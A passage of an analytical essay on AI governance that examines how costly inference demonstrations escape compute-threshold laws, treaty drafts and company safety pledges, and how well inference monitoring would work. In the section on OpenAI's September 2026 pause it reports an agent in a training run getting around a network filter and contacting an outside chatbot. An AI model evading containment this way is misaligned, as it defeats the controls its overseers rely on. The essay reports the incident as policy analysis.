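*BDH-CQ* also describes a system with 150 million weights that scores 29.5% on the public puzzles for $0.0007 each. It is this cheap because it was trained specially on ARC-style puzzles, including generated ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* used a general open-weight model without such training and reached 57.5% at $0.25 a puzzle. Berman's 2024 system had scored 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle, so outsiders could get a similar result for roughly a hundredth of the cost, though the two tests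 used different procedures.

General estimates also show prices falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. He calculated a median of 73-fold for a broad index of tests. A weighted average of the same data was about 32,000-fold, but only 27-fold without one group of results that included the expensive o1. Like the o3-preview comparison, these estimates can overstate the fall in price if the first system to reach a score was very wasteful.

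Prices have fallen so widely that o3-preview's record probably caused little of the decline on ARC-AGI-1. The record's fame may have drawn extra effort to these puzzles, and training on similar ones makes them cheaper to solve without lowering the cost of much else. Mostly, though, the demonstration showed early what newer models would soon do at ordinary prices.

### The case for showing what models can do

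In 2023, Christiano argued that a team he had helped set up to test models for dangerous abilities should publish more about what language-model agents can and can't do. His main reason was early warning, which he thought outweighed the risk of attracting investment to AI. A developer that underestimates its own model will protect it too lightly, and governments tend to respond to abilities they have seen. Specialists already have a good sense of what models can do, so publication mainly informs everyone else. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from faster progress, but called the estimate wild.

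Christiano also doubted that acceleration does as much harm as people fear. If nobody explores what existing models can do with better harnesses, the unused potential builds up, and a small investment later could release it all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He also thought a day when AI is very powerful might be worth twice as much as a day now, in which case the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. But his range for the later slowdown was 0 to 0.9 days, so the trade could be clearly bad or clearly good, and he did not recommend accelerating agents deliberately.

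His more controversial claim was that agents built from weaker models are safer than a stronger model with the same ability, because they work in steps that people can read. Critics replied that companies would train agents end to end with RL instead of assembling them from readable parts. Later developments partly support the critics. RL was central to o1 and R1, and companies now hide the raw reasoning of their leading models from customers. Distillation further weakens the claim, because a model trained to answer directly no longer needs to write out its steps.

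The case for publication doesn't depend on that claim, and some of the critics supported sharing test results. But they still worried that people working on agents today would learn how to build better ones around future models, so the half day might never be recovered. They also worried that companies might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. One suggestion was to publish the best result on each task without naming the model, which would keep most of the warning and remove some of the prestige.

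Another reply was that the effect depends on whether someone would have run the experiment anyway, which is a useful test for costly demonstrations. OpenAI announced a higher record within days of Berman's in 2024, and several outsiders applied similar methods to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, so any single entry probably changed little. A laboratory that reveals a new method years before others would find it probably has a larger effect.

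Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made an argument similar to Christiano's after Google upgraded Deep Think, which people thought at the time was the old model with more inference. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, Brown wrote that anyone willing to build a harness and spend even more could already go far beyond Deep Think, so safety tests should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of inference. Mowshowitz agreed about the tests but thought releasing such a system adds more danger than Brown suggested. He argued that working out how to spend $1,000 well is much of the work, so a product that does it for the user gives a malicious person a real advantage. By the same reasoning, publishing a score is less dangerous than publishing the harness.

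### How much time a high price buys

Ord sees an advantage in high costs. If the first system that can do some job as well as a person costs more than the person's wages, few people will use it at first. Researchers could study it, and governments could see it demonstrated, before it changed the economy. Using 100 times more inference per task also means the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

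The length of this period depends on how fast prices fall. If they fall 50-fold a year, the median rate Ruiloba Portilla cites, a system that costs 1,000 times too much becomes affordable in about 21 months, rather than the five years Ord first estimated for o3. On ARC-AGI-1, it took less than 14 months for models to pass o3-preview's score for less than the $5 human price. That is enough time to run a careful study, but probably not enough to pass a law that depends on it.

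A high price also gives little protection when someone needs to succeed only once. Ord acknowledges that a thief who wants help with a chemical weapon could afford to spend a huge amount on a few questions. A period of high public prices helps only if outsiders know the capability exists, and Ord warns that a company could use inference to train better and better models internally without outsiders knowing how far it had got. Banning the company from publishing its demonstrations would keep some ideas from rivals, but it would also deprive everyone else of the warning, and the company could still train on the results.

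## Laws and treaty proposals that count training compute

Laws and treaty drafts with compute thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not the computation later used to run it. If a developer trains a model below a threshold and then matches a stronger one by drawing 1,000 samples per task, the extra samples don't automatically create new duties. In the EU, the European Commission could still act on the result, because it can put a model under the strictest rules on the basis of its capabilities. Researchers have proposed several ways to include inference in such rules, but each either misses some costly demonstrations or covers much ordinary use.

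### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 80 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone then draws 1,000 samples from it for each of 100 mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and matches the score of a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. An exchange rate of 1.4 would give a gain of this size. At 50,000 tokens per sample, the sampling takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train the smaller model.

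The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities, and presumes a model has these capabilities if the "cumulative" computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The example model was trained with less than a tenth of that computation. Its developer has only the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Sampling the model adds nothing to the training total, so it doesn't change these duties.

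California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification by the developer. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The example model triggers none of these duties, no matter how many samples anyone draws from it.

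A developer can also demonstrate a model above California's threshold without having to publish a release report. The report is required when the developer makes the model available to others, and access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count. OpenAI's o3-preview, which ARC Prize tested but nobody could buy, would have fitted this exception if the law had existed then.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought the act closer to California's law, also covered distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A clause like this can cover a cheaper model that acquires an ability from an expensive one. It would not cover the example, because sampling a model is not distillation.

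The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has proposed much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, and ban such training above 10^23 FLOP.

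The developer of the example model would therefore have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. But nobody would need permission to draw the 1,000 samples, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also explicitly excludes prompting and other methods that do not change the parameters.

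Under that definition, Google DeepMind might have needed the inspectors' approval to run AlphaProof on a single old olympiad problem, because its test-time RL used up to 4 × 10^22 FLOP on each one at its largest budget. A system that found the same proof by search alone would not have needed approval.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second at full speed. At that rate, they would need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP but only 14 hours for the 100 mathematics problems. Real systems run more slowly, but the large difference between the two times remains. The limit would therefore make a secret training run very slow but would hardly hinder a demonstration.

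| Rules | Training threshold | Developer's duties for the example model | New duties from the 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Basic duties for general-purpose models | None, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | Reporting, approval and monitoring | None, but larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |

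Records could also keep rising under the MIRI draft because it would let people keep running models from before it took effect, including some trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. A larger inference budget or a better harness could still improve those models' results. Scher and colleagues accept that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They see OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that training limits may become less effective, but think the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

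Other treaty proposals mostly have the same gap. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for a single international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and includes a higher threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It also describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that would ban development above a level of "unacceptable risk" instead of a number of FLOP. Such a standard could account for inference, but someone would have to decide how large an inference budget to assume.

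### When the operator is not the developer

Many of the demonstrations came from people who had rented a model. If an outsider like Land runs the 1,000 samples, none of the thresholds applies to him. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained or began to train a frontier model. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual cut-off at a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, and the outsider does none. Even if the sampling counted, it would be less than a three-hundredth of the cut-off.

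The outsider may still have duties if he sells a product built on the model. The AI Act regulates systems used for high-risk purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, regardless of the model's size. Those duties depend on the product's purpose, so generating a thousand samples instead of one would not change them.

California came closer to regulating harnesses in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill also covered a copy of a large model "combined with other software", which could describe a harness. But the original model already had to be above the threshold. An earlier draft had covered any model trained with enough computation that it could be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on common benchmarks. The final version replaced this test with fixed thresholds for computation and cost, which are easier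 to apply but do not reflect how well a smaller model performs.

### Where European law already considers inference

The EU's threshold counts some inference that takes place during training, so Ansari's description of it as not addressing inference is true only of running a finished model. The AI Act's introductory text includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, and so do the Commission's guidelines. When a developer has a model write a million solutions and trains a new model on the best ones, the compute used to write the solutions counts towards the new model's total. The same reasoning applies to answers a model generates during RL.

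The compute used in a costly demonstration could therefore count toward a later training run. If the developer of the example model trained a successor on the winning samples, the 8 × 10^20 FLOP used to produce them would arguably become part of the successor's total. That amount is too small to matter unless the developer repeats the exercise on a much larger scale.

Ord writes that although inference used in training can take a model over the EU AI Act's threshold, the Act requires oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, which finds that the Act does apply to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but he adds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference. The disagreement matters for demonstrations like o3-preview, where the developer publishes a score without releasing the model to the public.

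The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, also requires them to take inference compute into account, as Ord notes. When signatories test for dangerous abilities, they are supposed to adjust the inference budget and the harness to bring out what the model can do, and to give testers enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. This helps reveal abilities that a small budget can hide. However, the safety chapter applies only to models that already count as posing a systemic risk, so the code would never require the developer of the example model to run such a test.

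Under Article 51, the Commission can designate an individual model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. This is the only one of the four sets of rules under which the 1,000 samples could lead to new duties for the developer.

It is debatable whether costly inference demonstrations should count as evidence under the EU AI Act. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a regulator could point out that the example model matches a 10^26 model on a benchmark. Its developer could reply that it does so only in mathematics, with a perfect checker and a budget few customers would pay for. The Act doesn't specify how much inference to allow in the comparison. If an outsider ran the test, the developer would take on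 new duties because of someone else's spending. The Commission could act only after someone had produced the evidence.

### Proposals for bringing inference into the rules

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of 10^11. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model then counts as having used 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold. The error may not change the result, since they expect most gains from extra inference to stop after two or three orders of magnitude.

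The low baseline is a more serious problem, because an ordinary answer already exceeds it about a thousandfold. Asking the model for a few paragraphs would therefore make it count as a 10^26 FLOP model. A regulator could avoid this by taking the model's normal use as the baseline. With an exchange rate of 1.4, the example model would then count as slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, but only in mathematics and only after someone had paid for the samples.

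Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge two other difficulties. Heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so few developers may want to use it to avoid a threshold. In mathematics and programming, where Pistillo and Villalobos expect inference to replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, regulators would also have to watch much smaller models. The two counted hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with about 20 above 10^25.

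Ord suggests a simpler change, in which the law would keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for most models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. A developer would know before release which threshold applied, and nobody would have to convert one kind of computation into the other. Ord mainly worries that this would make the rules more complicated and blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

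The lower threshold would miss the example model, which used 8 × 10^23 FLOP. It would also miss demonstrations like Greenblatt's, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o for long reasoning and he supplied the search himself. The leading developers now train most of their strong models to reason, so the lower threshold would soon stop being an exception and might in practice replace the higher one. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, while fewer than 40 organisations had trained one above 10^24 FLOP. At that time, the change could have raised the number of regulated developers from none to a few dozen.

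Another approach leaves the thresholds alone and changes the tests. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies three problems:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a model trained below a threshold can match a frontier model by using more inference.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a test at one inference budget doesn't show what the model can do when customers later use a larger one.
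- **Reasoning opacity:** outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and the reasoning they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

His main example of the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This is good evidence that the EU's threshold can miss a strong model. It is weaker evidence that inference explains the result, because both models reason at length before they answer and DeepSeek's training methods may explain much of it.

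Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Regulators could add these requirements to the EU's Code of Practice without waiting for new research. He acknowledges that developers cannot control the budget after releasing a model's weights, and suggests a written disclosure in that case. The proposals also don't cover smaller models trained on a stronger model's outputs.

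A per-call limit would not cover the example demonstration, because each of the 1,000 samples is a separate call and could stay within the declared budget. The same is true of Land's system, which combined up to 29 candidate answers from several models. *The Inference Gap* discusses how agents compound the problem by making hundreds of calls for one task, so a natural extension would be to declare and test a budget for the whole task. The developer would still have to guess how much an outsider might spend.

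In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and a direct limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system. The second limit is about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips at full use. It could restrain a company that wanted to run very many copies of a model together as one fast system.

Aguirre's proposed limit on computing speed would not have affected o3-preview. In the larger test, OpenAI generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle in 13.8 minutes, or about 69,000 tokens per second. If the model had 100 billion weights, that is 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about one seven-thousandth of the limit. Running all 100 puzzles at once would still have used less than a fiftieth of it. A limit low enough to stop the test would also stop an ordinary service with about 1,400 customers who each receive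 50 tokens per second. A speed limit also doesn't cap total compute, so an operator could generate the same 1,024 samples more slowly.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate companies instead of models, and should focus on the largest developers, which it could identify by a measure such as spending on AI research. Ord thinks the growth of inference inside training may strengthen the case for this approach, because outsiders can't easily see what a company has built before it releases anything. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's work on o3-preview without anyone having to decide how much of the result came from training.

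A rule that applied only to large AI companies would not have covered Land, whose complete public run cost about $2,400, and probably not a start-up like Poetiq. This may be acceptable if the aim is to supervise the organisations most likely to build dangerous systems, but not if it is to prevent any new record. SB 53 partly follows this approach by placing its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. But the law applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a rich developer that relied on smaller models and heavy inference.

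### What the companies that run models could monitor

All these proposals require someone to observe how people use a model. Ansari's September 2026 survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. He found that 15 are based on products that companies already sell. Two more could be ready within a few years, two need further research, and one exists only as an idea. The available tools include records of the tokens each request uses, identity checks on customers, limits on the rate of requests, output filters and account suspensions.

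These tools would reveal a good deal about a demonstration on a rented model. The company providing the model knows which account sent the requests and how many tokens it used. It may not know that 1,000 requests were attempts at the same problem, or that the customer had a program to pick out the right answer. A customer can also divide the work among companies, as Land did by using models from three. Rate limits contributed to the failed calls that slowed his runs, but they did not prevent the record.

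Ansari then rated how well each tool would work against four kinds of opponent (a model's developer, the organisation that runs it, its users, and people who retrain or adapt it) at three levels of resources. He rated 13 of the 20 tools adequate against users with few resources, but only three adequate against users with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model, he rated 17 tools inadequate and three partially protective: secure hardware that can certify which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits.

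Most of the tools depend on the honesty of whoever runs the model, and a state with its own chips and a copy of the weights can switch them off. Ansari considers rate limits partly effective because a state would still have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a government doesn't need commercial scale to break into a network or solve a few hard problems.

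The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari rates whether a company sells the basic technology, which is a lower standard than whether a regulator could rely on it. But the finding about states hardly depends on the exact ratings, and it is a particular problem for treaties because a government that could not trust a rival to report its training runs would have even less reason to trust the rival's records of inference.

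### Training thresholds as a first filter

Most of these critics would keep training thresholds. Ansari considers them useful for deciding which models deserve attention, but insufficient alone. Ruiloba Portilla examined MIRI's thresholds and concluded that they are still useful, because models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget in his data. He recommends setting the thresholds to allow for a possible jump in capability from inference. But his data don't cover repeated sampling, so they offer limited reassurance about the example here.

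Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that capability tests have a weakness as a trigger because they can find only the dangers their designers thought of, whereas a limit on computation also applies to models with unforeseen dangers. They would instead use broad capability tests to adjust the limit. Regulators would lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less training computation than its predecessors.

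The relative ease of physical inspection is another reason to keep training-compute thresholds. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, whereas Ord notes that an operator can spread inference across many data centres. Inspectors who can find a few large training clusters may have little chance of finding all the chips running a finished model.

A first filter needs to select the models that someone should examine more closely, even if it doesn't detect every record. A model it misses may never get the test that would reveal what it can do with a large inference budget. Regulators can address this by setting the threshold below the level of training that causes concern. To examine every model that could, with 1,000 times its usual inference, perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, they need a threshold of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at an exchange rate of 2, or 7 ×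 10^22 FLOP at a rate of 1.4. Based on counts from the end of 2024, that could mean examining hundreds of models instead of about 20.

The burden of such a margin depends on what happens to the models it covers. Examining several hundred models would be manageable if most needed only a short test at a large inference budget. The EU already requires technical documentation for language models above roughly 10^23 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, however, a lower limit would ban more training runs, including many that would not have produced a dangerous model at any inference budget.

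## What AI companies have promised to hold back

AI companies have also made promises to restrict themselves. These range from a sentence in an essay to a halt on running their strongest models. Most apply when a company trains or releases a model, so they would permit a costly demonstration with a model that already exists. The clearest exception is a pause OpenAI announced in September 2026, which covered evaluating and running models as well as training them.

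### Anthropic's early intention and Claude 3

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It added, "we aim to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)." These statements were weaker than the promise not to advance the frontier that many people in AI safety came to believe Anthropic had made. Anthropic had trained the first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but began to deploy it only after the gap to the best public systems had narrowed.

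The sentence about demonstrations would apply to a thousand-sample run on a year-old model as well as to a new model, and few later promises would cover both. But it has no specific trigger, and a company can think carefully about a demonstration and then go ahead with it.

The stronger version of the promise comes from other people's accounts. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him of a commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. As he recalled it, the commitment covered only launches, so it arguably would not apply to a test like o3-preview's, which used a model nobody could buy. Critics often shortened the commitment to "not advancing the frontier", and the same test could well have broken that version.

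Anthropic also made a different case to investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which the company planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time. Anthropic argued in the deck that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 and other rivals on most common benchmarks. Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, saw this as a broken promise. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise. They also thought the advance was small, since GPT-4 was a year old and OpenAI probably had stronger unreleased models. Anthropic noted that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4.

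The first reply is correct about the published record, but it doesn't settle what Amodei said in private. The second depends on whether the frontier includes unreleased models. If it does, Claude 3 may not have advanced it at all. Otherwise, Opus probably did, by a small margin. That margin is harder to judge because Anthropic also reported scores that used more inference, taking a majority vote over 32 answers. With voting, Opus's score on GPQA, the science test, rose from about 50% to about 60%, although the prompt changed too.

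Amodei later defended the wider strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices if it is ahead of them, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He was defending advancing the frontier under some conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a general promise not to advance it.

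### Effective compute

Starting in September 2023, companies published safety policies with more definite triggers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

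Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half the FLOP, a run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate it from measures such as the model's error at predicting text. Effective compute therefore includes advances from better algorithms, which a threshold that counts only FLOP can miss. But it still describes the trained model, so drawing 1,000 answers from that model doesn't change it.

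A policy that converted inference into training compute would have been triggered very quickly. A fourfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in inference compute at an exchange rate of 1.4, and to a sixteenfold increase at a rate of 2. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples on o3-preview would have passed Anthropic's trigger at either rate, but so would many ordinary changes to a product's reasoning settings.

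The companies instead accounted for inference in their tests. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger and added a second, which required new tests after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from a harness or expert prompting. A costly demonstration would not have triggered new tests by itself, but it would have been relevant evidence in the next round. That round could come too late, since Land put GPT-5.2 into his system and had a record within about two months.

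OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closer to covering whole systems. It applied to new frontier models and to agentic systems, including significant ones used only inside the company, if they substantially raised the capability frontier, so an agent built around an existing model could qualify. A single benchmark run is harder to classify, because the framework governed deployments and a company can publish a score without deploying anything. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so these versions are best read as a record of how the companies first approached the problem.

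### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, companies were making promises about the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

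OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards.

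The wording is ambiguous about demonstrations. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI paused every evaluation of these models, including tests in which a model only reasons and answers. If the phrase applies to all three activities, OpenAI could still have repeated the o3-preview test, as long as the model used no tools. On either reading, the pause would have stopped an attempt at an Erdős problem in which the model runs code and checks its proof in Lean. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a pause of "training and evaluation", which slightly favours the first reading. OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

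OpenAI's pause did restrain costly demonstrations for a time, although the company was worried about agents getting out of control, not about records. The pause covered only its most capable models, so someone with an older model and a better harness could still have set a record. The pause also did not stop OpenAI from publishing results. In October the company released more than 700 mathematical proofs, which it may have produced before the pause.

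### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's main restraint applies to the start of a training run. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pre-training of the company's next model, planned for November, would not begin until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei's two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. No incident prompted the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by January.

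According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale experiments, which would make up for some of the lost time. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

This delay allows a demonstration with an existing model, which would need very little of the computing power that the delay leaves free. If o3 had 100 billion weights, the 48,000 A100 chips that could train a model of that size in a week could repeat all four of OpenAI's o3-preview tests in about three minutes at full speed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would spend the six weeks on post-training, which the announcement doesn't rule out. Another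 commenter thought that such a public statement would make it risky for the company to use the delay as cover, since an employee might expose it.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress. The post still concludes that the company probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the models available for demonstrations improved while the next one was delayed.

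Holding back a release has a similar limit, because a model can set a record in an outside tester's hands while its developer keeps it from the general public. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The UK AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks before that period ended.

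Anthropic's other new restraint is closer to a limit on how it uses a finished model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company. UA.News reports that he compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rods, because it would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

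Whether a demonstration has to wait depends on its purpose. If Anthropic ran a week-old model on 68 open mathematics problems to see how many it could solve, the run would probably be allowed. If the company collected the successful proofs to train the next model, the run would be capabilities research and would have to wait. The computation could be identical, and the company might decide to train on the proofs only after seeing them. Both runs would be allowed after the fourteenth day, and a demonstration with an older model would not have to wait at all.

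Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access like an employee's, could check those decisions. Amodei proposed them in September, partly to make such commitments verifiable, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Their presence would make a false claim about the 14 days riskier, but they would still have to judge what a run was for.

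These measures are also easy to withdraw. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company tells investors that the essay's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

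### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of a suitable milestone, a successor to the current methods for monitoring a model's chain of thought.

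Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A tester takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gives to each actual token, based on the tokens before it. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p.

OpenAI scores its base models, meaning its models after pre-training, on how well they predict a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and a model scoring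 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

An inference demonstration doesn't affect the measure, which depends only on the base model and the test text. Suppose OpenAI draws 1,024 answers to an ARC puzzle and submits the most common one. The model still gives every token in the code snapshot the same probability as before, so its perplexity is unchanged however many puzzles the system solves. Reinforcement learning after pre-training doesn't affect the measure either, because OpenAI scores the base model. Someone could design a variant in which the model reasons before predicting each token, but the score would depend on how much reasoning the tester allowed.

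Pachocki acknowledges this gap. Mint's *Explained* quotes his caveat that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". He also says that companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near that floor may bring large gains in ability.

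OpenAI's history shows how large the gap can be. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's models went from 5% with GPT-4o to 90.5% with GPT-5.2 Pro. If the industry had set its limit slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023, it could have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model with a better score, while allowing GPT-5.2 and probably o3. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

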